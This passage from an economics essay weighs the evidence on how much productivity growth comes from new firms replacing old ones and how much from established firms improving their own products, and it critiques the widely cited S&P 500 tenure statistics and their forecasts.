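Loren Brandt, Johannes Van Biesebroeck and Yifan Zhang attributed 72 per cent of the growth in Chinese manufacturing productivity between 1998 and 2007 to entry and exit, compared with the American figure of 25 per cent. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (2015, revised 2021), Asturias, Hur and colleagues set out to explain the difference. Part of it arises because the Chinese figure covers nine years and the American one five, so they converted every estimate to a five-year equivalent. They then combined their own calculations for Chile and South Korea with earlier studies that had used the same formula for total factor productivity in manufacturing.

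| Country and period | Unit | Growth in GDP per working-age person (% a year) | Net entry's share, as measured (%) | Five-year equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States 1977–82 | plants | 0.4 | 25 | 25 |
| United States 1982–87 | plants | 3.7 | 14 | 14 |
| United States 1987–92 | plants | 1.6 | 35 | 35 |
| United Kingdom 1982–87 | plants | 3.3 | 12 | 12 |
| Japan 1994–2001 | firms | 1.1 | 29 | 23 |
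| Portugal 1991–94 | firms | −0.5 | 19 | 26 |
| Portugal 1994–97 | firms | 3.4 | 11 | 16 |
| Chile 2001–06 | plants | 2.7 | 23 | 23 |
| South Korea 2009–14 | plants | 3.0 | 25 | 25 |
| Chile 1990–97 | plants | 6.4 | 49 | 39 |
| Chile 1995–98 | plants | 4.0 | 36 | 50 |
| South Korea 1990–98 | plants | 4.3 | 57 | 41 |
| South Korea 1992–97 | plants | 6.1 | 48 | 48 |
| South Korea 2001–06 | plants | 4.3 | 37 | 37 |
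| China 1998–2001 | firms | 6.4 | 41 | 58 |
| China 2001–07 | firms | 9.4 | 62 | 54 |

Net entry supplied 22 per cent of productivity growth on average where income grew by less than 4 per cent a year, and 47 per cent where it grew faster. Asturias and colleagues converted figures measured over other lengths of time to five years, using a model fitted to the American economy in which net entry's share is about 18 per cent over three years, 25 over five and 41 over ten. The results depend heavily on this model, which raises Chile's figure for 1995–98 from 36 to 50 per cent. But the model's ten-year share is 1.6 times its five-year share, close to the ratio of about 1.5 in American data for 1977–87.

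Chile and South Korea are the most useful cases because each has both fast and slow periods in similar data. The relative productivity of new and closing plants changed between these periods, but their market share did not change consistently. In Korea's fast period of 2001–06, new plants were 7.3 per cent more productive than the industry had been at the start, and closing plants were 18.9 per cent less productive. In the slower period of 2009–14, new plants were 2.4 per cent below the industry's starting level and closing plants were 10.5 per cent below it. The records leave out plants with fewer than ten workers, so a plant that grows to ten can look new. Asturias and colleagues tried other cut-offs where the data allowed, and the results changed little.

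The Korean industry's average productivity rose by 17.6 per cent between 2001 and 2006, so even good entrants, which were 7.3 per cent above the starting level, were below average by the end. This suggests that much of net entry's contribution came from unproductive plants closing. Asturias and colleagues repeated the exercise with Melitz and Polanec's formula and again found that net entry mattered more in periods of fast growth.

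Their explanation uses a model in which anyone can pay to try out a business idea. The quality of each idea is a matter of luck, but the average idea gets better by 2 per cent a year. People with good ideas open firms, and existing firms improve by about 1.9 per cent a year. As better firms enter, they hire more workers and push up wages, until the least efficient firms can't cover their costs and close. The economy settles at 2 per cent growth, with net entry supplying 25 per cent of productivity growth, as in America. If the government makes it harder to start a firm, the country is poorer, but both figures stay the same.

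Asturias and colleagues then modelled a country 15 per cent poorer than the United States because starting a firm costs too much, and removed the extra cost. More people try out ideas, wages rise and weak firms close. Output grows by 4.6 per cent a year for five years and net entry supplies 60 per cent of productivity growth, before both return to their old levels. Removing a barrier that stops new firms from using the best technology has nearly the same effect, but here people start firms because better technology makes running one more profitable. Lowering the cost of staying in business raises output but reduces average productivity, because weak firms survive. Chile and Korea did not follow this last pattern. Their governments had admitted more foreign investment and reformed their banking systems, which fits the first two kinds of reform.

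If the model is right, the large shares of growth from entry and exit in China, Chile and Korea reflect rapid catch-up after governments removed an obstacle. They would not show that replacing firms makes economies grow fast in general. The American figures don't support that claim either, since the share was smallest when growth was fastest.

The model also shows that net entry's share of growth is a poor guide to whether entry is necessary. Net entry supplies only 25 per cent of productivity growth in the model's steady state, yet the long-run growth rate depends entirely on how fast new firms' ideas improve. Surviving firms improve too, but newcomers drive up wages until only firms that have nearly kept pace can stay open. The model can't prove that an economy needs new firms, however, because it takes the yearly improvement in new ideas as given.

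### New shops, old chains

Net entry seems to contribute much more to growth in output per worker in American services than in manufacturing. Foster and colleagues found that it was the main source of that growth in a small group of car-repair industries. In retailing, *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2006) found that virtually all the growth in output per worker during the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing much less productive ones.

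Many of the new shops counted as entrants belonged to existing firms, so the gains can't all be credited to new firms. In the early 1980s, firms with a single shop still made most retail sales in the United States, and national chains then spread across the country. Much of the productivity gap that Foster and colleagues measured was between independent shops that closed and new shops opened by large national chains.

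Measuring firms instead of plants can change the result considerably, as the two-firm example shows. Suppose that C, the newcomer with a productivity of 1.2, is a second plant that firm A built. The plant figures don't change, so net entry still supplies 0.17 of the 0.21 rise. In the firm figures, A now has the whole market and a productivity of 1.11, and no firm has entered. The entry term falls from 0.12 to zero, leaving net entry at the 0.05 from B's closing. A's improvement and expansion account for the rest of the rise.

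The retail record may even be evidence that old organisations can keep improving, since established chains drove much of the change. But independent shopkeepers' firms did disappear.

Asturias and colleagues treat plants and firms as the same thing in their model, partly because the Chilean and Korean records don't show who owns each plant. They defend this by noting that firms less than four years old opened 76 per cent of new American plants between 1980 and 2000. But in that figure a corner shop counts as much as a warehouse store, and a few hundred large branches could easily contribute more to productivity than thousands of small start-ups. Firm-level figures can also mislead, because when one company buys another and keeps its factory running, the acquired company can vanish from the records although nothing in the factory has changed.

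### What the sums leave out

Most of these studies don't observe how much a plant physically produces, so they estimate it by dividing the plant's revenue by an average price for the industry. Suppose two bakeries use the same flour, ovens and hours to make 100 loaves. If the new one charges a tenth less per loaf to attract customers, it looks 10 per cent less productive. Melitz and Polanec cite research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson that found that entrants do charge lower prices than established firms. Revenue figures therefore understate how productive newcomers are, and lower prices may explain some of the gap between them and survivors in Slovenia. Conversely, a firm with little competition can raise its prices and appear to have become more efficient.

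In *The Reallocation Myth* (2018), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, two of the three economists whose estimates NBER describes, made a more basic criticism. They disputed that much of American growth comes from workers and capital moving from poor firms to good ones. If it did, they argued, the revenue an extra worker or machine brings in should have become more similar across firms over time, and they found no sign that it had. They accepted that many jobs move between firms. But a firm that improves its product wins customers and has to hire, so the movement may be a by-product of innovation, and they attributed most innovation to established firms improving their own products.

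The plant records give Hsieh and Klenow some support, because net entry's share of growth in American manufacturing becomes small when economists compare entrants with survivors. But the American factories that closed had been less productive than those that survived, so their closing raises the average whichever comparison economists use. It is also hard to explain growth in American retailing, or in Korea's fast-growing years, without the closing of weak plants. Hsieh and Klenow's test of differences in returns also can't rule out a steady gain from reallocation. If new inventions keep opening gaps between firms as fast as the movement of workers closes them, the gaps will stay the same size even though the movement raises productivity every year.

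There may be no correct way to divide the credit for growth. If a bakery invents a better oven and then hires its rivals' bakers, the town's productivity rises because of both. The oven alone would have improved only one bakery, and the hiring alone would have helped only if that bakery was already better than its rivals. Any formula that splits the gain into shares adding up to 100 per cent has to put the part that depends on both changes somewhere, and the methods differ largely in where they put it.

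## Who does the innovating: new firms or established ones?

When a surviving factory becomes more productive and wins customers, its census record doesn't show whether it improved goods it already made or took over a competitor's product line, and only the second is creative destruction. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow tried to separate the two in *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019), which covers American private firms outside farming between 1983 and 2013. They concluded that most growth came from established firms, and that firms' improvements to their own products contributed more than displacement by established and new firms combined. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that economies improve mainly by replacing firms. The figures below come from the paper's last working version, dated May 2018.

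### What each kind of innovation does to jobs

Garcia-Macia and colleagues distinguish three sources of growth: creative destruction, firms' improvements to their own products, and new varieties, which are products that don't replace any particular existing product. In lecture slides, they illustrate the first two with the Boeing 777, which competed with Airbus's A340 and improved on Boeing's own 747. In retailing and services, a new outlet counts as a new product.

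Economists would ideally track which products displace others, but detailed sales records exist mainly for groceries and similar goods, and many innovative firms never patent anything. The three economists therefore used the Longitudinal Business Database, a Census Bureau register of employment at every private workplace. It has no product data, so they inferred innovation from how many jobs each firm gained or lost.

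In their model, the number of workers a firm employs on a product is proportional to *q*^(σ−1), where *q* is the product's quality and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. They set σ at 4, so employment rises with the cube of quality, and a 7.5 per cent improvement adds about 24 per cent to the product's workforce. Suppose firms A and B each have one product and 100 workers. If A improves its own product by 7.5 per cent, it adds about 24 workers. If A makes the same improvement to B's product instead, it adds about 124 workers, while B closes and its 100 jobs are lost. Customers gain equally in both cases.

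A firm can shrink even if no competitor takes over its products, because wages rise as other firms improve, and a firm that stands still can then afford fewer workers. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues simulated an economy with only own-product improvement, firms that failed to improve shrank by about a quarter over five years, and no firm shrank by more than that or closed. In their simplest economy with only creative destruction, most of the growing firms doubled in size, and most of the shrinking firms that survived lost half their workers. A chart of job changes would therefore have thin tails, meaning few extreme changes, in the first economy and thick tails in the second.

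Neither own-product improvement alone nor displacement alone fits American job records. Over five years, shrinking and closing firms shed about 30 per cent of all jobs, which own-product improvement can't explain. In a 2025 VoxEU column, Klenow cited job losses on this scale as a reason to give creative destruction a prominent role in growth. But very large changes in firm size are too rare for displacement to dominate. Firms that grew to less than three times their size supplied between 32 and 37 per cent of new jobs. The mix of growth sources that best fitted the records for 2003–13, with 73 per cent of growth from own-product improvement, predicted that these firms would create only 21 per cent of new jobs, when they actually created 36 per cent, and more displacement would have made the fit worse.

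Closure rates give a similar hint. If large firms were large because they had taken over many products, and rivals captured each product independently, a large firm would almost never lose all of them. A small firm has roughly a one in three chance of closing within five years. A firm with sixteen products, each as likely to be lost as the small firm's only one, would have about a one in 43 million chance of closing in that time. Large firms in the database are on average about sixteen times the size of small ones, yet close at about 6 per cent a year, against 8 per cent for small firms. Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer that large firms are large mostly because their products are better.

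### The shares

The estimate also uses the share of workers employed by new firms, which limits how much those firms can have contributed, and the growth of total employment. Because the average size of firms barely changed, employment growth indicates how many new varieties appeared. The estimates below give each source's share of growth in total factor productivity.

| Source of growth (%) | 1983–93 | 1993–2003 | 2003–13 |
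|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction by entrants | 19.1 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Creative destruction by incumbents | 8.4 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| New varieties (all from entrants) | 13.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Own-product improvement by incumbents | 59.1 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| *All entrants* | 32.5 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| *All incumbents* | 67.5 | 77.0 | 79.2 |
| Productivity growth (% a year) | 1.66 | 2.30 | 1.32 |

Own-product improvement's share of growth rose because the other sources shrank. It contributed 0.98 points of growth a year in 1983–93 and 0.96 in 2003–13, so established firms did not get better at improving themselves. Over the same period, the contribution of creative destruction fell from 0.46 points to 0.30 and that of new varieties from 0.22 to 0.06, and nothing made up for what newcomers had stopped contributing.

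In information technology, creative destruction supplied a larger share of productivity growth during the boom than before or after it. The share was 17 per cent in 1983–93, 36 per cent in 1993–2003 and 15 per cent in 2003–13. In those periods productivity grew by 11.8, 26.4 and 10.0 per cent a year respectively. Similarly, entry and exit in Chile and South Korea contributed most in years of fast growth. Even during the boom, however, firms' improvements to their own products supplied 61 per cent of growth in information technology. Garcia-Macia and colleagues warn that their method treats each decade as a steady state, which is a poor fit for a boom.

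The shares also depend on the assumption that an improvement is worth as much, on average, whoever makes it. The estimates for 1983–93 imply that in any five years, the firm that already made a product improved it in 69 per cent of cases, another established firm did so in 9 per cent and a new firm in 22 per cent. These add up to 100, which would mean that every product in America got better every five years, and that is hard to believe. If all improvements are equally large, the credit given to displacement and to firms improving their own products roughly follows these counts. If new firms made rarer but larger advances, they would deserve more credit. Larger advances should also have brought them more workers, but incumbents were about three times the size of entrants. However, it takes years to hire staff, raise money and find customers, and Garcia-Macia and colleagues accept that such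 delays could hide part of what young firms contribute.

### Two studies that disagree

Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, used the same kind of records but did not simulate an economy. They estimated how much each firm innovated from the rate at which it opened and closed plants, the market share of those plants, and the growth of its surviving plants. They found that firms up to five years old supplied almost half of growth between 1982 and 2013, three times their share of employment. Large established firms employed a quarter of all workers and supplied a tenth of growth. The remaining growth, about two-fifths, came from established firms that were not large.

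The gap between "almost half" and the 21 to 33 per cent in the table probably comes from how the two studies treat young firms after they enter. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that firms of every age improve each of their products at the same rate. Their model therefore can't count a four-year-old firm that doubles its workforce every year as unusually inventive, and it underestimates how much larger established firms are than new ones. Klenow and Li instead credit each firm with the growth of its own plants, and young plants that survive tend to grow fast.

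Yet Klenow and Li also conclude that most growth comes from firms improving their own products. A three-year-old company can contribute to growth by improving its first product, so a large role for young firms doesn't imply a large role for displacement. It does make new firms harder to do without. If nobody started companies, after five years there would be no firms under five years old, and older firms would have to replace the almost half of growth that young firms now contribute.

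The other study reached a similar conclusion about new firms but a different one about what established firms do. In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, Akcigit and Kerr (2018) studied 23,927 American firms with patents between 1982 and 1997. They separated internal innovation, in which a firm improves its existing product lines, from external innovation, in which it acquires new lines, largely by capturing other firms' markets. Patent citations helped them tell the two apart, because a firm that builds on its own work cites its own earlier patents. They used these citations with Census data to fit a model in which the two kinds of innovation can differ in size.

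Akcigit and Kerr attribute 25.7 per cent of growth to new entrants, 54.5 per cent to external innovation by incumbents and 19.8 per cent to internal innovation. Established firms do most of the innovating here too, but mainly by displacing one another's products.

| | Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Klenow and Li | Akcigit and Kerr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | all private, outside farming | all private, outside farming | holders of patents |
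| Evidence | changes in employment | plants opened, closed and expanded | patent citations and Census data |
| Growth from new firms | 21–33% | almost half (ages 0–5) | 26% |
| Growth from own-product improvement | 59–73% | most | 20% |

The studies disagree partly because their samples differ. Firms with more than 500 workers make up 14 per cent of Akcigit and Kerr's sample but about 0.3 per cent of all American firms. The sample also leaves out restaurants and beauty salons, because they don't patent. Citations may exaggerate external innovation, since a firm improving its own engine can cite a rival's patent. Employment data may understate it, because a firm with a hundred products that captures one more grows so little that the gain looks like an improvement to a product it already had.

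Garcia-Macia and colleagues can rule this out only if most firms have few products. Their estimates imply that about nine in ten have just one, but the researchers know of no data that would test this for the whole economy. In manufacturing, where the census does list products, firms make almost three times as many products as they have plants. The closure rates of large firms support the single-product estimate, but only weakly, because a firm's products can fail together if its managers are bad or its bank withdraws credit.

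Big firms lean towards improving what they already sell. Akcigit and Kerr estimate that a firm larger than 90 per cent of the others pays 25 per cent more for a major innovation than the median firm. In a 2008 survey of business research, larger firms also put a somewhat smaller share of their research money into areas where they had no sales yet, though the correlation was weak (−0.16).

### Where the estimates could go wrong

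Garcia-Macia and colleagues tested several objections by estimating the shares again with other measures. All the results below are for 2003–13.

| Measure of change in firms (% of growth) | Creative destruction | New varieties | Own-product improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment over five years | 22.7 | 4.6 | 72.7 |
| Same, without plants that changed owner | 19.7 | 4.1 | 76.2 |
| Employment over one year | 10.9 | 5.6 | 83.4 |
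| Adjusted using factories' output | 21.3 | 4.6 | 74.2 |
| Adjusted using factories' productivity | 49.2 | 9.8 | 41.0 |

The five-year rule for entrants looks arbitrary. Amazon, founded in 1994, counted as an incumbent before 2000, so most of the bookshops it drove out of business lost to an "established" firm. A shorter window reduces the measured role of displacement, because the method treats small job changes as firms improving their own products, and more of the changes within a single year are small. Firms that grew to less than three times their size created 54 per cent of new jobs over one year, against 36 per cent over five. The combined contribution of young firms hardly changes. With yearly data, firms in their first year supply 9 per cent of growth and those aged one to five another 14 per cent, for a total close to the 21 per cent under the five-year rule. Firms under fifteen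 years old supply 49 per cent. These figures assume that firms of all ages improve their products equally often, so they can't settle the disagreement with Klenow and Li.

Using jobs to measure innovation is a more serious problem, because a firm that invents a labour-saving machine may produce more with fewer people. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used manufacturing output instead, the shares barely changed. They then calculated how many workers each factory would have had if its productivity alone determined its size. Productivity changed more abruptly than employment did, and the estimated share of growth from creative destruction more than doubled, to 49 per cent.

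Both measures are imperfect. Firms hire and fire slowly, so employment smooths out sudden advances and makes displacement look like gradual improvement. Productivity figures contain errors that look like sudden advances. Some job losses also have nothing to do with innovation. Garcia-Macia and colleagues cite tax records showing that profits fall steeply when an owner-manager under 65 dies, and their method would count the resulting closures as creative destruction. I would put displacement's share of growth between a quarter and a half. Even at the upper figure, established firms' improvements to their own products account for about two-fifths of growth.

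Firms also buy ideas. Suppose ten engineers found a company, invent a better battery and sell the company to an established carmaker. The ten jobs move to the carmaker, the start-up disappears from the register, and when the carmaker puts the battery into its existing model, the method counts the gain as own-product improvement. Garcia-Macia and colleagues keep mergers in their main estimate, partly because a firm may buy another to improve its products. Leaving out plants that changed owner lowers the rates of job creation and job destruction by about seven percentage points each, but lowers the share of growth from creative destruction by only three points. This check doesn't show who invented the battery. Ideas that firms license, copy or gain by hiring engineers are even harder to trace. The 73 per cent is therefore the share of growth that came through established firms' own products,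 and the share that those firms invented must be smaller.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues also say that their accounting doesn't show how the sources of growth affect one another. New firms may discourage established firms' research or encourage it. If established firms improve their own products largely because they fear new firms, an economy closed to new firms would lose more than the 21 to 33 per cent of growth credited to them.

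### When a firm replaces its own product

"Own-product improvement" often means that a firm replaces a product rather than steadily refining it. A phone maker, for example, brings out a new model and withdraws the old one a year or two later. Suppose one firm has the whole market and replaces a model whose productivity is 1.0 with one whose productivity is 1.2. Statisticians using the formula from the census studies would attribute the entire gain to entry if they tracked models, but to improvement within a surviving firm if they tracked firms. Both results are correct, because the firm improved by replacing its product. Such replacement is common in American manufacturing, where individual plants frequently add and drop products while they continue to operate.

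Evidence that established firms produce most growth therefore counts against the need to replace firms, but their designs may still need replacing. Garcia-Macia and colleagues' data can't distinguish a firm that keeps improving one design for thirty years from one that discards six designs in that time.

When a rival's product displaces a firm's own, customers decide, and the firm cannot block the change. When a firm considers replacing its own product, its managers decide, and they may delay for fear of cannibalising existing sales, as the established disk-drive makers did. A firm can partly avoid this problem by selling both products and letting customers choose. Boeing, for example, kept building 747s until 2022, more than 25 years after the 777 entered service.

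A firm that replaces its products also keeps what they share, such as its staff, its head office and its managers' habits for choosing between projects. This gives it an advantage over a newcomer if its skills carry over to the next product, since the newcomer has to build those skills from nothing. But if the firm's problem is how it chooses projects, the next product will come out of the same flawed process.

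## How long leading firms last, and whether that is changing

If established firms produce most improvement, one might expect the leading ones to keep their places for decades. The best-known statistics suggest that they don't. These statistics measure tenure, the number of years a firm has spent in a stock index, usually the S&P 500, a list of 500 large American companies that a committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices maintains. Consultants and fund managers often report that average tenure fell from 61 years in 1958 to fewer than 20 recently, and they take this as proof that creative destruction has sped up. But the numbers come from several reports that contradict one another, and some are forecasts.

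### The tenure figures, edition by edition

The series goes back to Richard Foster, a director at McKinsey (not the Foster of the census studies). In *Creative Destruction* (2001), he and Sarah Kaplan wrote that companies on S&P's original list had stayed there for 65 years on average, and that by 1998 a member could expect to stay only 10. Innosight, a consulting firm co-founded by Clayton Christensen, then published a new edition about every two years. The table uses the blog Value Investing World's summary of the 2012 edition, Innosight's own summary of the 2016 edition, and Wladawsky-Berger's (2020) summary of the 2018 edition. Huron, the consulting group that owns Innosight, publishes the text of the 2021 edition.

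| Edition | Average tenure in years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61 (1958), 25 (1980), 18 (2012) | 75% of the index replaced by 2027 |
| 2016 | 33 (1965), 20 (1990) | 14 years by 2026; about half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2018 | 33 (1964), 24 (2016) | 12 years by 2027; about half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2021 | 30–35 (late 1970s) | 15–20 years during the 2020s |

One Innosight report put average tenure in the S&P 500 at 25 years in 1980, and another put it at 30 to 35 years in the late 1970s. Both can be right only if tenure fell by at least five years in a very short time. Innosight's figures of 18 years for 2012 and 24 for 2016 would mean that tenure rose by a third in four years, although Innosight warned both times that it was shrinking.

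The 61 years for 1958 can't be how long firms had been in the index. The S&P 500 was a year old then, and the list of 90 stocks that preceded it dated from 1926, so no firm could have been in either for more than 32 years. CFO, a business publication, calls the figure an "expected tenure", which makes sense if somebody projected it from the small number of firms leaving at the time. Imperial College London's *Why companies die* gives the same 61, 25 and 18 as the average age of the companies, which is a different measure.

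The investment firm Apollo plotted these numbers as one line in a February 2026 chart, *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*. The chart takes 61, 25 and 18 from the 2012 edition and 33 and 20 from the 2016 edition. Its last point, 15 years for 2026, matches the bottom of the range that Innosight forecast in 2021, so the chart presents five estimates and a forecast as if all six were observations. It also omits Innosight's figure of 24 years for 2016. If that figure replaced the forecast, the last three points would be 20, 18 and 24, and the line would end with a rise.

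### From replacements to years

Because the index has a fixed number of places, average tenure can be calculated from turnover. If 22 of the 500 firms leave each year, turnover is 4.4 per cent, and each place changes hands about every 23 years (500 ÷ 22). This is the average length of a completed stay if turnover continues at that rate for a long time. A tenure of 61 years corresponds to about 8 replacements a year, 25 years to 20, and 14 years to 36.

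The average time that current members have already spent in an index is a different number. Suppose an index has two places. One firm holds the first for forty years, while ten firms hold the second for four years each. The eleven completed stays average 7.3 years. On a random day, the two current members will have been there for 11 years on average, and their stays will eventually average 22 years. Any of these figures could appear in a headline as "average tenure". If turnover doubled tomorrow, the stay projected from turnover would halve at once, while the average stay so far would take decades to fully reflect the change.

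A single unusual year can distort a projection. Siegel and Schwartz (2006), in *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, counted 917 firms that joined the index between 1957 and 2003, about 20 a year. The peak was 1976, when S&P added 60 companies, 40 of them financial firms. S&P was changing what the index covered, so the peak is weak evidence about innovation.

This may explain why the figures for the years around 1980 conflict. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, Foster charted a seven-year moving average. In an index of 500 firms, a tenure of 25 years means 20 replacements a year, or 140 in seven years. Without the 40 financial firms there would be 100, or about 14 a year, and the tenure would be 35 years. Leaving those firms out would be enough to turn Innosight's earlier figure into its later one, but it is a guess that Innosight did so.

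Counts of replacements show a smaller rise in turnover than the tenure series. *Quarterly Changes May Not Be Constant* (Preston, 2025) reports nearly 800 changes between 1995 and mid-2025, or about 26 a year. That implies an average stay of 19 years, against 25 years for the period that Siegel and Schwartz studied. The two periods overlap, so this comparison understates the rise in turnover. But Huron's text gives only 20 changes in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020, which would imply an average stay of 26 years. The Acquirer's Multiple (2020) reprints the conclusions of Michael Mauboussin and his colleagues, who found that turnover was rising, "but not at a dramatic rate", and that it came in waves.

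The Fortune 500, the magazine *Fortune*'s list of the largest companies by revenue, has a similar history. MIT Technology Review's *On Innovation and Disruption* reports that the number of companies replaced each year rose from 29 in 1955–93 to 39 in 1995–2011. But after 1994 *Fortune* began to include non-industrial firms, which rise and fall more, and mergers also increased.

I think companies' stays in the S&P 500 probably became shorter between the 1960s and the 1990s, though nobody has measured the change consistently. Nobody has established that stays have kept getting shorter since then, and the figures for 2016 and for 2018–20 are evidence against it.

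### Forecasts that have come due

Innosight's 2016 forecast that average tenure in the S&P 500 would be 14 years by 2026 was almost certainly wrong. It would require S&P to replace about 36 firms a year, ten more than the average since 1995 and nearly twice as many as in 2018–20.

The prediction that half the index would be replaced in ten years is harder to judge, because the result depends on whether one counts all departures or only those of original members. Shearwater's *The S&P shows staying on top is getting harder and harder* gives the reasoning behind the 2018 version, which is that turnover of 5.2 per cent a year adds up to about half the index in a decade. The sum is 52 per cent, but it counts some places twice, since some of the firms that leave in the eighth year, for example, will have joined in the third. If every member is equally likely to leave, only 41 per cent of the original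 members will have gone after ten years.

The historical figure is lower still. Ro (2024) quotes David Kostin of Goldman Sachs, who calculated that 36 per cent of the index turned over in the average ten-year period since 1980. Twenty-two replacements a year would produce that share. If the forecast meant that half of the 2016 members would disappear by 2026, it required about 33 replacements a year. S&P made 58 in the three years from 2018 to 2020, so it would have had to make about 40 in each of the other seven. On that reading, this forecast has very probably failed too. If any 250 changes count as half the index, it required 25 a year and may have come close.

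The 2012 forecast that 75 per cent of the index would change by 2027 works the same way, since fifteen years at 5 per cent adds up to 75. At that rate only 54 per cent of the original members would have gone, and at 22 replacements a year only 49 per cent. To remove three-quarters of them, S&P would have had to make about 44 changes a year. On the generous reading, both forecasts describe an index that changes 25 members a year, and Breakingviews' *Rare S&P 500 stasis reflects key investing tenet* (2025) gives that number as the ordinary average. Innosight presented the ten-year forecast as a "storm warning" to executives.

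Foster and Kaplan's forecast has held up better. They expected no more than a third of the major corporations of about the year 2000 to survive the next quarter-century "in an economically important way". At 22 replacements a year, a third of the index's members would remain after 25 years. If their figure of a ten-year tenure had been right, only 7 per cent would remain.

### Why firms leave the index

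S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, has objected to the way people use these numbers. It pointed out that mergers and acquisitions cause about two-thirds of exits, and that the buyer and the company it buys are usually both members. When one member buys another, a smaller company joins the index, but the acquired firm's factories, products and revenues remain in it under the buyer's name. A firm may even leave because its technology was so good that a larger one wanted it. The publisher suggested that it would be better to count only the firms that leave because they have shrunk or gone bankrupt.

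Preston estimates that around 70 per cent of deletions since 1995 followed from corporate events. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *What Drives S&P 500 Rebalance Turnover* (2023), these events include mergers, spin-offs, restructurings and bank failures in which the federal deposit insurer takes over, so a few of them are failures. Mauboussin and his colleagues classed about a third of all removals as failures, because the companies had given shareholders poor returns and earned little on their investments.

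If a third of 25 departures a year are failures, about 8 firms, or 1.7 per cent of the index, fail each year. At that rate a member would last about 60 years before failing, if nobody bought it first. This is close to the 61 years that Innosight gave for 1958, but the match is a coincidence, because the older figure presumably included mergers. The 60-year estimate also overstates how long firms last, since a company in trouble often sells itself before it collapses.

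Mauboussin and his colleagues found that S&P 500 turnover rose and fell reasonably closely with an index of innovation, but more closely with merger activity. Merger waves also depend on share prices and on how easily firms can raise money. Mergers can therefore be part of creative destruction or have nothing to do with it, and turnover in a stock index can't show which.

### Whether the risk of disappearing rises with age

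Tenure figures cover only the few hundred largest firms, but *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined 26,561 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It tested whether the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving firm disappears within the next year, changes as firms age. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales to the stock-market database and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

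Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 per cent of these deaths. Bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 per cent, and another 15 per cent of the companies had lost their listing.

Daepp and colleagues first estimated a half-life (the time by which half of a group has gone) of 7 years, using only firms that were born and died within the study period. This is too short because it leaves out every company still trading in 2009, including the longest-lived. For example, it took almost 12 years for half of the companies born in 1975 to disappear. When Daepp and colleagues used methods that count a surviving firm as having lived at least as long as they had observed it, they got half-lives of 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years. Mauboussin and Callahan's *Birth, Death, and Wealth Creation* (2024) similarly reports that roughly half of American public companies over the past century traded for ten years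 or less.

Each year about 6 or 7 per cent of the remaining companies disappeared, and the rate was roughly the same whether they had been listed for five years or thirty. This pattern held in every industry, and for mergers as well as other kinds of disappearance.

Fewer companies died in their first few years than would be expected at a constant death rate, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors. The best-fitting curve also levelled off with about 8 per cent of companies still alive, which suggests that some firms last much longer than they would at a constant rate. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 10 per cent of all companies disappeared every year and the world had 100 million of them, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi, reputedly the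 oldest of all, dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

A flat hazard rate is evidence against the simplest version of the ageing claim, that firms become steadily more likely to die as they get older. Aghion and Howitt's model of leadership also produces a flat rate. But the rate for a group of firms can be flat even when individual firms' risk of dying rises with age.

Suppose 100 companies start out, half of them sturdy, with a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, and half frail, with a 15 per cent chance. The average risk is 10 per cent. After ten years about 30 sturdy companies and 10 frail ones remain, and the average risk has fallen to 7.5 per cent because more of the frail ones have gone. If the average risk is still 10 per cent at that point, the individual companies must have become at least a third more likely to disappear. Daepp and colleagues found that companies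 do differ in this way, with those that were larger at birth living longer.

The study's definitions also limit the result. A company that has traded privately for sixty years is assigned an age of zero on the day it lists its shares. Nearly half of the deaths were mergers, so the hazard rate reflects how attractive firms are to buyers as much as how well they adapt. A firm that could no longer change might survive for years on its savings or brand and look healthy in these data. Testing the ageing claim requires evidence on what firms do as they grow older.

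*On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), a study of firms in general, reports signs that the mortality of early-stage companies has risen over time, possibly because companies that cost little to set up are easier to abandon. Higher mortality among young companies could lower the average company lifespan even if large firms are as secure as before.

### Industry leaders have become harder to displace

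Another way to measure leading firms' security is to track whether they keep their rank. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, ranked the firms in each industry by sales and calculated the chance that a top-four firm would no longer be in the top four after four years. This chance rose for several decades from 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000.

The turning point fits the S&P data better than the usual story of ever-shorter tenure. Foster and Kaplan put tenure at 10 years for 1998, and Innosight put it at 18 for 2012 and 24 for 2016. These figures would also fit leaders being least secure around the turn of the century. The methods differ too much for this to count as confirmation, but the agreement is suggestive.

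Mergers don't seem to explain why leading firms are now displaced less often. James Bessen notes in ProMarket (*Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*, 2022) that dominant firms have bought other companies at a lower rate since the late 1990s. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), Bessen, Denk and colleagues compared the leaders with the second tier on research spending, economies of scale and lobbying, and found that the gaps had not changed at a time that would explain the decline. Investment in proprietary software, which a firm writes for its own use, had changed enormously. Walmart and Amazon, for example, use such software to manage their stock and shorten delivery times, and a smaller rival can't buy it.

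Bessen and colleagues calculate that these investments can account for most of the decline in displacement, and they think the software caused it. Less displacement could also lead to more investment, since a firm that feels safe in its market has more money and more reason to build systems that pay off over ten years. Higher profit margins, however, were associated with more displacement, perhaps because they attract challengers.

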